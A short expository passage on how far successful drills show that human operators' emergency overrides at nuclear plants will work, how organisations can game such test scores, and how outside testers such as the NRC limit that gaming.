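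A few successful trials are weak evidence that failures are rare. If an override works in all 30 trials, its true failure rate could still be nearly 10 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 trials without a failure, or 75 years at one trial a quarter. Testers can combine results from many operators, but the average may hide a few who would almost certainly fail. Good results on seeded faults are stronger evidence about those kinds of fault than about anything else.

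Scores also become less reliable when an organisation has a reason to improve them. Managers might choose easy faults, warn staff about drills or train them only on the faults in the test. They could also change what the score covers. In the example of 12 overrides, removing emergency shutdown from the list would raise the worst case from 0.20 to 0.50 but leave operators with one fewer way to prevent a disaster.

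Outside testers can make this harder by choosing the emergencies themselves and keeping the planted faults secret. The reactor rules give outsiders some of this control. Plants can run their own annual tests, but the NRC has to approve the training programme, can ask to see the tests and may give its own instead.
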